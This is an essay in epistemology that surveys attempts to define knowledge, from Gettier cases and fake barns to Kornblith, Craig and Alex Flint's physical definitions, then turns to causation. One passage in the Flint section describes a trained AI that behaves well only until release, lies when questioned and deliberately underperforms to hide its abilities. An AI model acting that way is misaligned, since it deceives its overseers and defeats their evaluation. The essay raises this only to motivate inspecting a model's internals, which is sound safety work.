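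If the facades move closer a mile at a time, nobody can say exactly where Henry stops knowing. That alone is not a contradiction, because "know" could simply be vague, as "tall" is. The contradiction appears when we add a principle that many people would also accept:

- Henry does not know when facades surround the barn.
- He would know if nobody had built the facades.
- Nobody can take away what a person knows by sight merely by building things that he never sees and that do not affect him or what he is looking at.

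If Henry knows that he sees a barn before anyone builds the facades, and building them cannot take his knowledge away, then he still knows afterwards. This contradicts the intuition that he does not know once the facades are there. Ned Hall found a similar conflict among principles about causation.

A defender of safety will reject the last claim. On this view, whether a belief is knowledge can depend on surroundings the person never notices, just as whether a ladder is safe can depend on the ground it stands on. This is coherent, but the enemy's success in the fourth variation then counts against it. Giving up the first claim is less of a problem, since most members of the public already reject it. Gendler and Hawthorne suggested that the ordinary concept of knowledge may never have supported a stable verdict that Henry lacks knowledge until philosophers shaped it.

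JTB still gives the wrong answer about Smith even if we reject the verdict about Henry. Rejecting that verdict does help the simple causal theory, but the hologram of the hidden spring would remain a problem for it.

### Could JTB be right about Smith?

Brian Weatherson argued in *What Good are Counterexamples?* (2003) that JTB might be true even if everyone judges that Smith does not know. His argument does not depend on surveys. It uses a theory of meaning that he took from the philosopher David Lewis, on which a word stands for whatever best combines two qualities. It should fit how people use the word, and it should be a natural property, one that marks a real similarity between things and is not just a miscellaneous list. In outline:

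1. JTB agrees with how people use "know" in nearly every case.
2. Definitions that also agree with them about Gettier cases are long, complicated and arbitrary.
3. A word's meaning depends on both fit and naturalness, so a simple property can be what a word means even if it fits people's use slightly less well.
4. Therefore "know" may mean justified true belief, and people may simply be mistaken about Smith.

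Whales show how this could happen. Many people once called whales fish. It seems better to suppose that their word stood for a simpler kind of animal and they were wrong about whales than that it meant "fish or whale" and they were right. Weatherson thought philosophers should at least have considered treating Smith's case the same way and trying to explain why it misleads people. The agreement that Machery and colleagues found does not rule this out, because people in every country can share a mistake, as they share optical illusions.

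The best reply is that justified true belief is not an especially natural property. It groups people who are right because of their evidence with people who are right by coincidence, and the difference matters for more than how we use the word "know". Williamson's example is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house for a diamond. If he knew there was a diamond in the house, we can understand why he kept looking. But suppose he believed it only because someone had told him, falsely, that there was a diamond under the bed, when it was actually in a drawer. He would probably have given up after looking under the bed. In either case he could have had a justified true belief that there was a diamond in the house, so that description leaves out a difference that helps to explain what he does.

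The comparison with whales also supports the reply. People stopped calling whales fish after learning that they breathe air and suckle their young. Someone who hears about Smith already has all the relevant facts and still denies that he has knowledge. Nobody has a simple definition of what Smith lacks, so Weatherson's second premise still has some force. But "justified" isn't simple either, and a definition that uses the word without explaining it looks shorter than it is.

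Weatherson's approach is more persuasive where judgements are divided. If a simple theory implied that Henry knows, a philosopher could reasonably accept it despite her hesitation about him. She would need a much better theory than JTB to overrule the verdict about Smith.

Marques Segundo defends JTB against Gettier's own cases while accepting the intuition that Smith does not know. He argues that Smith's belief is false. When Smith thinks "the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket", he is thinking of Jones, so he actually holds the false belief that Jones, who will get the job, has ten coins. On this view, most Gettier cases are cases of false belief and only those like Henry's are genuine counterexamples, which is nearly the reverse of what the surveys suggest.

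His main evidence is that Smith would be surprised to get the job himself, but that shows only that Smith also has a belief about Jones. People routinely hold both a specific belief and a general one that follows from it, and in Gettier's story Smith sees that the general claim follows and accepts it. If he had bet that the successful candidate would have ten coins in his pocket, he would have won.

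### Are concepts clusters?

Another explanation is that people's judgements are fine and it was a mistake to expect exact conditions for knowledge. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the LessWrong post *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, made a related complaint in *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* (2011). He called the work after Gettier a "cottage industry" of definitions and counterexamples, and used it as an example of philosophers spending thousands of pages on which definition to use instead of which facts are true.

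A later post on the forum, *Conceptual Engineering*, states the alternative view more fully. On this view, a concept is a bundle of regularities that people have found useful to group together. Its members have what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, meaning that each shares features with some of the others, but no single feature need be common to all. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s supported this idea by showing that people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and classify it as a bird more quickly. *Conceptual Engineering* argues that if concepts work like this, a counterexample is no reason to look for a better definition, because nobody should have expected a definition to survive every case.

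Rosch's results do not establish this by themselves. Sharon Armstrong and colleagues found in 1983 that people rate some odd numbers, such as 3, as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has an exact definition. Degrees of typicality may reflect how people recognize examples, not what makes something an example.

A cluster can also have exact conditions. Let each feature f be 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and give each a weight w. Then something falls under the concept when

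w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ... + wₙfₙ ≥ t

for some threshold t. This is a necessary and sufficient condition, though it may be a long one to write out. With five equally weighted features and a threshold of three, there are ten different ways to have exactly three features. Exact conditions are missing only if the weights or the threshold are themselves unsettled, because they differ from person to person or change with the context. The evidence about Charles, Jim and Henry suggests that this is partly true of "know".

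The cluster view handles Smith's case less well. He has a true belief, good evidence, faultless reasoning and a normally trustworthy source, so he should score highly. But he lacks a connection between his evidence and the fact that makes him right, and counting his separate features leaves that out. We could add the connection to the list and give it a large weight, but we would then have to say what it is, which is what Clark, Goldman and Nozick were trying to do.

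A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's post wrote that Nozick's definition of knowledge "completely nails it", but withdrew the claim after another reader, Tyrrell McAllister, gave a counterexample. The first reader had also suggested that words tend to have short definitions because the brain can run only short procedures to decide whether they apply. This suggestion was reasonable, but a procedure for recognizing knowledge could be a weighted score, or could work well on ordinary cases and give no stable answer about fake barns.

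Even if no exact definition exists, counterexamples can teach people something. Balcerak Jackson (2012), in *Conceptual Analysis and Epistemic Progress*, distinguishes bad reasoning from a lack of evidence. Someone who denies that brothers are male siblings has reasoned badly, but someone who accepted JTB before hearing of any Gettier case only lacked evidence that a new example could supply. She concludes that the scarcity of short analyses is no reason to be pessimistic about progress. Smith's case supplied new evidence because it drew attention to the connection between a person's reasons and the facts, and most people who consider the case agree that this connection matters.

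## Was the concept of knowledge the wrong thing to study?

Hilary Kornblith thinks epistemologists should study knowledge itself, as chemists studied water, rather than the concept of knowledge. When people say whether Smith or Henry knows something, they show how they apply the concept, and chemists did not find out what water is from evidence of that kind. Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), kept the concept as his subject but asked what people need it for. On both approaches, a theory of knowledge can disagree with some verdicts about cases.

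### Knowledge as a natural kind

In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, Kornblith (2002) compares the epistemologist to someone who collects samples of an interesting stone to find out what they have in common. The collector starts with obvious examples. If the samples share some underlying structure that explains their colour and hardness, they belong to a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone has a concept of it. The collector may then discover that one of the obvious examples is a different mineral.

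The comparison relies on a theory of meaning from Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. On this theory, "water" stands for whatever kind of stuff most of the original samples were, even if people had false beliefs about it. Many people once wrongly thought that water was an element, but they were still talking about water. Frank Jackson, a defender of conceptual analysis, objects that anyone who gives up what is most central to a concept has changed the subject. Kornblith replies that the samples determine what the subject is, so even central beliefs about it can turn out to be false.

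Theories of knowledge itself, rather than of the concept, are still open to counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some epistemologists already thought of analyzing knowledge as similar to a chemist analyzing a sample. If someone claims that knowledge is reliably produced true belief in the way that water is H₂O, a possible case of one without the other would still refute the claim. Kornblith's approach changes how much an intuition counts as evidence that someone has described such a case.

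He accepts that intuitions have to count at first, when there is no theory, and that epistemologists learned important things from them. But he thinks untrained judgements should count for less as a theory improves, just as an expert's classification of a stone replaces a beginner's. He adds that a mineralogist can ignore an imaginary stone if the laws of nature rule it out. That doesn't justify ignoring Gettier cases, because the laws of nature allow clocks to stop and motorists to drive past facades.

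Kornblith draws on the history of science for evidence that intuitions about knowledge can be mistaken. Descartes thought knowledge required certainty because he believed no lasting science was possible without it. Scientists succeeded without certainty, and hardly anyone now shares his intuition. But this was a change of mind about a general requirement, and some judgements about particular lucky beliefs seem to have lasted much longer. Most philosophers today would agree with what Dharmottara said around 770 about the mirage.

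### What a plover knows

For his own theory, Kornblith turned to cognitive ethology, the study of how animals perceive, remember and solve problems in their natural surroundings. One of his examples is the piping plover, a small shorebird that nests on the ground. When a predator comes near, the plover may move away from the nest, dragging a wing as if it were broken, and the predator follows. In experiments with human intruders, Carolyn Ristau found that plovers can learn to tell threatening people from harmless ones.

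Kornblith's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Described only as movements, the displays have little in common. To explain them, ethologists have to say what the plover believes and wants: it believes that an intruder is near the nest and wants to lead it away.
2. A belief is enough to explain a single display, because the plover would do the same if it were mistaken.
3. Explaining why the species has the capacity to form such beliefs takes more. The capacity helped plovers to survive and breed because it tended to produce true beliefs about their surroundings.
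4. The explanation therefore relies on true beliefs that come from a reliable capacity.
5. Ethologists call these beliefs knowledge, and human knowledge is the same kind of thing.
6. So knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

Kornblith's conclusion is a form of reliabilism, which Goldman had reached by thinking about cases. But Kornblith can respond differently to a counterexample. If the best theory implies that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, Kornblith can treat the intuition that Henry doesn't know as a mistake, like a beginner's misjudgment of a stone from how it looks.

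This response works only if the theory gives an answer in the disputed case. A chemist can test a doubtful liquid to find out whether it is water. But suppose a plover with excellent eyesight mistakes a log for a fox, and a real fox happens to be lying behind the log. A reliable capacity produced the plover's belief that a fox is nearby, but the belief is true only by accident. An ethologist explaining why plovers see well can ignore this bird, because such accidents are too rare to matter to the species. Nothing in the research settles whether the plover knows that a fox is nearby.

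Kornblith describes the beliefs he has in mind as "not merely accidentally true" and, a sentence later, as reliably produced. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), a handout for a Harvard seminar, points out this quick shift. The two conditions are different, as Zagzebski's argument shows and the plover with the log illustrates. So Kornblith has shown at most that scientists can do without the verdict about Smith, not that science overrules it.

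### Does ethology need knowledge?

Kornblith also gives the example of ravens that distract a hawk to steal its egg. Roth, in a review that shares the book's title, *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, objects that saying the ravens know something doesn't help anyone predict the theft, because ravens near eggs will do what they can to get them. This objection works better against attributing knowledge to the ravens than against attributing beliefs. An observer who knew only that ravens like eggs would not expect them to distract the hawk first, so attributing beliefs does help. But a true belief about where the hawk is would explain the trick as well as knowledge would.

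*A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* raises the related problem that even if the ethologist's explanation requires reliably produced true beliefs, it doesn't require us to call them knowledge. Kornblith could answer that an explanation in terms of H₂O is an explanation in terms of water, whichever word the chemist uses. But chemists had separate grounds for identifying water with H₂O, whereas Kornblith's argument is itself supposed to show that knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

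Natural selection also may not always favour reliable beliefs. Suppose that being caught by a hawk harms a small bird a hundred times as much as fleeing unnecessarily. The bird does best to flee whenever the chance of a hawk is above about 1 per cent, so most of its alarms may be false. Kornblith could say that the bird does not believe there is a hawk and is only being careful. That may be right, but then some of its success comes from caution, so we can't assume that a successful animal has mostly true beliefs about the danger it is avoiding.

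### Is there one kind of thing to find?

All water has the same molecular structure, and chemists have a theory of how that structure produces water's other properties. Roth argues that nothing similar unites reliable ways of forming beliefs. Sight, smell and memory work by different mechanisms, and all we can say about them in general is that they usually produce true beliefs.

Kornblith defines a natural kind as a cluster of properties that support one another when conditions change, as an animal's temperature and the salt levels in its blood do. He does not claim that instances of knowledge share a physical structure. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* asks how being a belief, being true and being reliably produced could support one another in this way. They can do so over many generations of a species. A reliable capacity produces true beliefs, these lead to successful behaviour,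 and the animals that behave successfully pass the capacity on. Biologists also study camouflage as a single subject, although a moth and an octopus hide by different means. So Roth seems to ask for too much when he asks for something like an atomic structure. But the process he overlooks only explains why these properties stay together in a capacity, and it gives us no way to tell an accidentally true belief from the rest.

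Scientists in other fields use the word "knowledge" for different things. Martin Kusch asked in 2005 why Kornblith had relied on ethology alone. Stephens (2016), in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, develops the objection with examples from cognitive neuroscience, where "knowledge" often means what a person has stored in long-term memory. One description he quotes includes "opinions and beliefs", some of which must be false. Stephens suggests that each science gives a partial view of the same natural kind. This is hard to accept if one science's category includes false beliefs and another's excludes them, unless there is independent reason to think both categories concern the same thing.

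The obvious way to choose between the categories is to ask which is closer to what people mean by "know", which requires consulting the concept again. Goldman thought this was unavoidable. He argued that epistemologists must first describe people's ordinary notions of knowledge, or they won't know what they are criticizing. Kornblith replied that chemists never had to begin with a long study of everyday ideas about chemistry.

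Goldman is right, up to a point. A clear example of knowledge is also an example of belief, true belief and reliably produced true belief, so we can't tell from the examples alone which of these we are studying. Samples of gold are also samples of metal, but people already meant to distinguish gold from other metals. Similarly, we leave out false beliefs and lucky guesses because we judge that they are not knowledge. Still, a few firm judgements may be enough to identify the subject, and Kornblith can accept those without accepting the much less certain verdict about Henry.

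By Kornblith's standard, the project succeeds if knowledge is unified enough to play a significant role in a successful scientific theory. If the things we call knowledge had no more in common than "ships and shoes and sealing wax", epistemologists would have to conclude that there is no such thing as knowledge. On the evidence so far, reliable capacities meet Kornblith's standard. It is less clear that reliably produced true belief does, because ethologists can explain a species' success by its capacities and an individual's success by its true beliefs, without a category that combines the two.

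### What is the concept for?

Craig thought that the concept of knowledge arose from the need to find someone who can be relied on for information. An animal may know a great deal without being a reliable source, as when a plover pretends to have a broken wing. Hanson (2010), in *The Epistemological Significance of Reflective Access*, examines Craig's approach alongside Kornblith's and argues that a philosopher who uses only one method is likely to miss something.

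Craig imagined a community without the concept of knowledge and asked why its members would come to need it. Michael Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of* describes this method as having two steps. The first is to work out what the concept does for people, and the second is to work out what conditions would govern a concept with that role. Craig's answer to the first is that people use the concept to identify good informants, because they cannot find out everything for themselves and have to decide whom to believe.

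Suppose a traveller wants to know whether a river is safe to cross. She can't check for herself, so she has to look for signs that someone else is likely to be right. One man crossed this morning, another has read the water gauge, and a third has lived there for years and is usually right. Each sign is a reason to trust the person, but none is necessary. A concept that developed from choices like hers would have typical features but no exact list of conditions. Nobody would have needed to decide how it applies when some of those features are present without the others.

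This also makes sense of the repairs to JTB. Good evidence, a causal connection with the fact and a reliable way of forming beliefs are all reasons to expect someone to be right. A definition that relies on one of them therefore fits most cases of knowledge, but a critic can refute it by describing a case in which that one is present without the others. If Craig is right, the failure of the definitions is unsurprising. Someone could still agree with him about what the concept is for and expect an exact definition, because a useful concept can have exact conditions, as "odd number" does.

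Craig also tried to explain why knowledge does not depend on the needs of whoever is asking. A diner who dislikes nuts can accept a waiter's guess that a dish has none, but a diner with a severe allergy needs someone who has asked the cook. Because people recommend informants to others whose needs they cannot foresee, they have a reason to agree on a standard high enough for most purposes. That standard is higher than "probably right" but does not require ruling out every possible error.

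The account also answers Mark Kaplan's 1985 argument that the distinction between knowledge and justified true belief makes no difference to someone trying to find out the truth. His reason was that, from her own point of view, checking that a belief is justified is the same as checking that it is knowledge. Smith cannot apply the distinction to his own belief, but someone deciding whether to trust him can if they know that his evidence is about the wrong man.

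Hannon extended Craig's approach, which he calls function-first epistemology, in *What's the Point of Knowledge?* (2019). He applies the idea that "know" picks out reliable informants to scepticism, the value of knowledge and Gettier's problem. He also reports that linguists have identified "know" as one of very few words with an equivalent in every language. This suggests that the concept meets a need people have everywhere, but doesn't show which need. Other philosophers have proposed that the concept marks when someone can stop inquiring, what she is entitled to assert, or what she may rely on in deciding what to do. Hannon raises the possibility that it has several functions.

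### Does a function settle the hard cases?

These functions can lead to different verdicts. If you tell someone that her ticket will lose a lottery with a million tickets, you are more likely to be right than almost any eyewitness, so by that measure you are an excellent informant. Yet philosophers generally deny that you know the ticket will lose, and many think you should not flatly assert it. A defender of Craig has to explain why someone so reliable does not count as knowing.

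Gettier cases present a more basic difficulty, because the people in them are right. Of the 1,000 invented beliefs with X, 45 were false and 5 were true by luck, so someone who relied on all of them would get 955 correct answers. If she could identify the 5 lucky believers and ignored them, she would lose 5 correct answers and avoid no errors. It is hard to see why a community looking for good informants would need a concept that excludes Smith.

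The best reply is that people choose informants before they know who is right, and usually ask them more than one question. Smith is right that the successful candidate has ten coins in his pocket, but he would give the wrong name if asked who that was. People who check whether an informant's evidence is connected with the facts will avoid many such errors. This generally useful habit could explain why people judge that Smith does not know, even though it gains them nothing in his case.

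The same reasoning gives no clear answer about Henry. He is right about the building in front of him but would probably be wrong about the next one. Whether he is a good informant depends on whether you want to know about that building or about barns in the district, and the function Craig describes does not determine which.

People also disagree about Henry, which supports Craig and Hannon a little. The support is weak because, if everyone had agreed that Henry does not know, a defender could have explained that too, by saying that nobody wants an informant who is about to make a mistake. A stricter test would be to predict the verdicts before collecting them. If the account is right, people should agree most about someone who would correctly answer both the question at hand and closely related ones, and disagree more about someone who would correctly answer only the question at hand. An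 account of the concept's function succeeds if it predicts such verdicts better than its rivals and explains why people have the concept at all.

Knowing what the concept is for can also help people who need a more exact rule than the ordinary word provides. A surveyor counting barns from motorists' reports should not treat anyone in Henry's position as knowing, because most of the reports from that district will be wrong. Someone who only wants to shelter from the rain in the building Henry is pointing at can safely take his word that it is a barn.

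## Does a definition of knowledge in physical terms escape the counterexamples?

An engineer inspecting a machine may also need a more exact rule than the ordinary word "know" provides. Suppose a computer searches a huge number of control programs for a robot vacuum cleaner and finds one that cleans well, though nobody understands how it works. If the program has built a detailed model of its owners' psychology, the owners would want to find out before it acts on that model.

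Alex Flint, the alignment researcher who defined optimizing systems, is especially worried about a system that works out that people are training it and behaves well only until they release it (*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, 2021). Questioning such a system may not help, because it could lie. A reader suggested looking at which bets it would accept, but Flint replied that it might lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent. He therefore wanted to find out what a machine has learned by examining its internals.

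In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of six posts, Flint (2021) asked what it means physically for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. His standard example is a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. He wanted necessary and sufficient conditions that would let someone test, at least in principle, whether knowledge is accumulating in a given corner of the container. The conditions could not treat "agent" or "computer" as basic terms. He reviewed the philosophical literature at the end of the series and found it disappointing because it concentrated on words and took for granted that there are subjects with beliefs. Like Kornblith, he wanted to study knowledge itself.

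### From resemblance to mutual information

Flint first proposed that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to resemble the whole system more closely, as a chart comes to resemble a coastline while a ship's crew draws it. We can test for this resemblance without asking anyone what the chart means. For example, we can check whether the darkness of each point on a street map helps predict the darkness of the corresponding point on the ground.

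The account fails if the crew store their chart as a computer file. The file is as good a map as a paper chart, but the charges in the computer's memory are not arranged like the coastline, and a single snapshot of them might not reveal any connection to it.

Flint's second account looks at many runs of the system instead of a single snapshot. It uses mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing tells us about the state of another:

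I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state. Suppose a computer with a camera looks for a box that is equally likely to be in any of eight places, and records where it is. Before the search, someone who could see only the computer's memory would need three questions to locate the box. Afterwards she would need none, so the memory has gained three bits of mutual information with the box's position. The gain is the same for any code that puts the memory in a different state for each place.

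But the light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's metal case, where it disturbs electrons and chemical bonds in ways that depend on where the box is. With fine enough measurements, someone could work out the box's position from the case too. Similarly, a rock orbiting the Earth picks up an enormous amount of information about human affairs from the light that strikes it. Flint judged that neither the rock nor the case gains knowledge this way, so mutual information is not sufficient for knowledge.

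Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, objected that the traces also depend on everything else that affected the light, and that this could hide the box's position completely. For example, suppose A is one bit of a message, B is a fair coin toss, and C records whether they differ. Someone who sees C without knowing B learns nothing about A. Ordinary noise rarely hides a signal this completely, and faint correlations add up over many traces, so the rock is probably still a counterexample. But Varma's objection shows that mutual information depends on a probability distribution. If we get that distribution by running the container many times, we have to decide what to vary between runs, and the laws of physics don't determine that choice. A defender of safety similarly has to decide which worlds are nearby.

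Flint also pointed out that everything has perfect mutual information with itself, so a rock would count as a perfect map of itself. A computer that used an electron microscope to chart its own processor would gain no mutual information with itself by doing so. This problem is less serious, because we can instead measure the mutual information between the processor and the part of the computer that stores the chart, as one reader suggested.

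### Recordings and models

A slight disturbance would wipe out the traces in the case but leave the record in memory intact. Flint's third account uses a related difference. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, which engineers sort into two groups, "high" and "low". Anyone who knows each cell's current group can predict its next one without knowing where any electron is. Flint calls a grouping that allows such predictions a digital abstraction layer. DNA has one too, with the four bases as its groups. On this account, knowledge accumulates in a region when the groups, not the detailed arrangements, gain mutual information with the system as a whole.

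This excludes the faint traces in the case and allows a computer to learn about its own processor. But it may not exclude every rock. Large scratches on a rock usually persist, so if we group the rock's possible states by their scratches, we can predict the next group from the present one. The rock would then have some knowledge of whatever scratched it.

Flint's own counterexample was a computer that records everything its camera sees and does nothing with the recordings. On this account, it accumulates more knowledge than a person who can't recall what she saw but can build models from it and act on them. The same problem arises for any definition that equates knowledge with mutual information, because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. *The Telephone Theorem* uses it to explain why a message degrades as people whisper it from one to the next. If X is the world, D is a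 recording and M is a model computed from D alone, then

I(X; M) ≤ I(X; D)

So a computer that replaces its recordings with a model never gains mutual information with the world, and usually loses some. Yet Flint wanted to detect such models. He would be mildly concerned to discover that his vacuum cleaner had kept its sensor data, and much more concerned if it had derived a sophisticated model of human psychology from that data.

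### Knowledge as an effect on action

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, turned to what knowledge does, suggesting that a system may have gained knowledge when its success has come to depend on the world being a particular way. For example, a computer listens for a satellite to work out where to send a message, and has enough power to transmit only once. At first, its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As the computer narrows down the position, it commits to it, and just before transmitting it would fail if the satellite were anywhere else. Flint devised a test for this dependence, using go-karts.

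1. Let a computer-driven kart approach a right-hand bend.
2. At the last moment, freeze the world and replace the bend with a left-hand one.
3. Compare how well the kart takes the new bend with how well it would have taken it by approaching it normally.
4. Repeat this with many similar courses. The more the switch harms the kart's performance on average, the more it had learned about the original course.

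Let P(e) be the kart's performance on course e when it starts there, and P(e₀ → e) its performance on e when someone moves it there from course e₀. The kart's knowledge of e₀ is the average of P(e) − P(e₀ → e) over the other courses.

A kart that plans its turns from camera images has already begun to steer right, so the switch harms it. A cruder kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, so it does equally badly with or without the switch. Adding a hard drive full of unused recordings to the crude kart makes no difference, so the test gives the answer Flint wanted about the data recorder. But the test also counts some things that are not knowledge, such as a drained battery. A kart that has drained its battery on a steep course will do worse on the next course than if it had started there.

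Flint gave up this account because it also excludes some knowledge. In his example, a ship's crew draws an accurate chart of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses or copies the chart. Nobody's actions ever depended on the chart, so on this account no knowledge accumulated as the crew drew it. Flint thought that anyone who had boarded the ship and watched the crew draw the chart would find it "strange to deny" that knowledge was accumulating.

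A reader called Pattern saw no difficulty, because the crew had acquired information and then lost it. Flint replied with the example of the vacuum cleaner. If a model counts as knowledge only when it affects what the machine does, the owners cannot use a test for knowledge to learn about a model before the machine uses it.

One possible repair is to ask what someone could do with the chart, whether or not anyone does it. Flint anticipated the reply that the ship might have survived, and stipulated a storm that was certain to sink it. But a navigator could steer by the chart even if none ever gets the chance, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. In the comments, John Wentworth suggested a model that could make this more precise, in which a lack of information is a constraint on action. A medieval smith who cannot distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them alike. A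 slip of paper with different symbols for different kinds of iron removes the constraint, and we can say what it would allow him to do even if he never reads it.

This handles the doomed ship, but it brings back the problem of the rock. The commenter duck_master argued that anyone who examined the rock for long enough could learn about human affairs from it, and accepted that the rock has that knowledge. To exclude the rock, we have to limit the reader's time, skill or instruments. Charlie Steiner argued that we count the chart as knowledge because we expect the world to contain people who can read charts. He thought a definition based on the chart's atoms would give odd results unless it also included a model of who might read the chart.

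Flint had resisted a similar suggestion about interpretation by asking whether an ordinary rock is really no different, objectively, from an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe that any intelligent species could decode. There surely is a difference, but "any intelligent species" describes possible readers. Simplicity doesn't capture the difference either. When duck_master suggested that knowledge is usable when its representation is simple enough, Flint gave the example of a piece of wood carved with a record of the moon's path over many nights. The carving is simple, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics is much more useful.

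### Should knowledge just be mutual information?

One reply to Flint proposed keeping "knowledge is just mutual information" as a basic notion and building richer kinds of knowledge on top of it. On this proposal, even a rock has knowledge in the basic sense. A thing learns, relative to a goal, if experience makes it better at achieving that goal, and information is accessible to it, relative to that goal, if the information helps it do so. An event that slightly rearranges a sleeper's cells leaves information in her body, but that information is not accessible to her if it never helps her do anything.

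Mutual information is a good starting point because it has an exact definition and useful theorems that don't depend on intuitions about rocks. Calling it knowledge need not cause confusion if everyone remembers that the word has a technical sense, as "work" does in physics. But the owners of the vacuum cleaner need a richer notion, and Flint replied that this now requires defining a goal. Another reader asked how the proposal differed from Flint's method of starting with a simple definition and refining it when it failed. The difference is that the rock no longer refutes the basic notion, though each richer notion still has to account for the data recorder and the ship.

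Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, had already proposed a richer notion of information that relies on survival instead of arbitrary goals. They count only the information a system has about its environment that it needs to maintain its own existence. To identify it, they consider whether the system would still keep itself in a state of low entropy if its correlations with the environment were scrambled. Scrambling the traces of light on a rock presumably makes no difference to how long the rock lasts, so those traces don't count. But their definition also excludes a chart that could not have saved the ship, and a model of human psychology that the vacuum cleaner can survive without. That may be right for the kind of information they wanted to define, but it makes their definition unsuitable for Flint's purpose.

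A later post, *Teleosemantics!*, starts from the fact that mutual information is symmetric. The coast carries as much information about the chart as the chart does about the coast, yet the coast isn't about the chart. According to the post, this is because the crew chose the marks on the chart to fit the coast, not the reverse. On this account, a symbol means whatever something has optimized it to reflect accurately. This distinguishes the chart from the rock without requiring anyone to use the chart. However, it is a theory of meaning, and an inaccurate chart also has a meaning. To turn it into a definition of knowledge, we would have to require that the chart be accurate, and then exclude charts that are accurate only by luck.

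The idea comes from philosophy, where it has its own counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories hold that what a representation is about depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses an imaginary creature that forms by chance as an exact physical copy of a person. No process has optimized its thoughts to reflect anything, so on this theory they are about nothing, though it behaves just as the person would. We could treat its thoughts as if they had the usual history, but then their actual history would no longer determine what they mean. This matters for Flint's project because, if meaning depends on history, examining a machine's present state may not be enough to establish what it knows.

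### Are these the same counterexamples?

Defining knowledge as mutual information avoids some of the old counterexamples. A stopped clock shows the same time on every run, so it has no mutual information with the actual time, even on a run when it happens to be right. Smith's belief about the successful candidate's coins has no mutual information with the number of coins in Smith's own pocket, if the two vary independently. Mutual information is a property of a whole range of situations, so one lucky success contributes little to it.

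Henry is still a problem, because someone has to choose the range. If we consider only the district with the facades, his belief that he sees a barn carries no information about whether he is looking at a barn or a facade, since he would believe it either way. If we consider the whole country, where most things that look like barns are barns, the same belief carries a good deal of information.

Luck also returns when we try to measure the knowledge in a single object. Chloe Thompson, commenting on Flint's opening post, suggested measuring how much an object r shortens the description of a fact x:

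K(x) − K(x | r)

K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x, and K(x | r) is the length when the program can use r as an input. On this measure, a dot placed at random on a map counts as knowledge if it matches an object's position. Thompson thought this was an advantage, because it would let us assess a rock from space that bears an inscription without knowing where the inscription came from. But the dot matches by the same kind of luck as in the stopped clock case. Thompson also considered averaging the measure over many cases to exclude chance, but found that the average is close to ordinary mutual information, which Flint had already rejected.

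Defining knowledge in physical terms therefore changed the counterexamples more than it removed them. Flint's cases concern whether anyone can use the information and whether anyone does, and have little to do with luck. He still rejected all four definitions because they disagreed with his judgements about what counts as knowledge, but duck_master judged the rock differently. One person proposed and rejected all four in less than a month, so their failure is only weak evidence that no physical definition exists.

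Flint could check his judgements against a purpose, and he warned that without practical goals the inquiry would become "an endless maze of philosophical examples and counter-examples". The purpose supports his view that a model matters more than the recordings behind it. It gives less support to his verdict about the doomed ship, because a model is harmless if it will certainly be destroyed before any machine can use it. An inspector could seldom be certain of that, however. Recordings can also be harmful. If another machine in the container can analyze the vacuum cleaner's videos, the owners have reason to worry, and they will not find that reason by examining the vacuum cleaner alone.

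## Did the analysis of causation fail in the same way?

Philosophers were trying to define causation during the same decades, and they also tested their definitions on invented cases. They wanted to define token causation, also called actual causation, which holds between particular events, as when a bottle shatters because somebody threw a rock at it. General claims such as "smoking causes cancer" describe a different kind of causation. The definitions went through a cycle of counterexamples much like the one that followed Gettier's paper. But from about 2000, philosophers and computer scientists could write their definitions in terms of equations and calculate what each one implied about a case.

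### Chains of dependence

The simplest definition is the one lawyers call the but-for test. An event c causes an event e if e would not have happened but for c. If C and E are the claims that c and e happen, the test is

¬C □→ ¬E

David Hume stated this definition in 1748, but he presented it as a restatement of a quite different one, that a cause is something regularly followed by its effect. Later philosophers mostly developed the regularity version, which can mistake a by-product of a cause for a cause. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, think a 1973 paper by David Lewis helped turn philosophers towards the but-for idea. Lewis held the past fixed when he considered what would have happened, so if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would still have been low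 and the storm would still have come.

The but-for test fails when there is a backup. *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, by Collins, gives an example. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy also has a rock and would have thrown it if she hadn't. Suzy's throw caused the shattering, but the bottle would have shattered without it. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because Suzy's throw does what Billy's would otherwise have done.

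Lewis's 1973 definition handles this case. He defined a cause as an event connected to the effect by a chain in which each event depends on the one before.

1. Suzy's rock is in mid-flight. It would not be there if she had not thrown it, so its being there depends on her throw.
2. By now Billy has seen her throw and has kept hold of his rock. If hers had not been in the air at this moment, the bottle would have survived. So the shattering depends on the rock in flight.
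3. A chain therefore leads from Suzy's throw to the shattering. No chain leads there from Billy's standing by.

But suppose both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle used to be. The second step fails, because if Suzy's rock had disappeared at any point in its flight, Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. There is no chain, so on Lewis's definition Suzy's throw was not a cause. This case is called late preemption, and the case in which Billy never throws is called early preemption.

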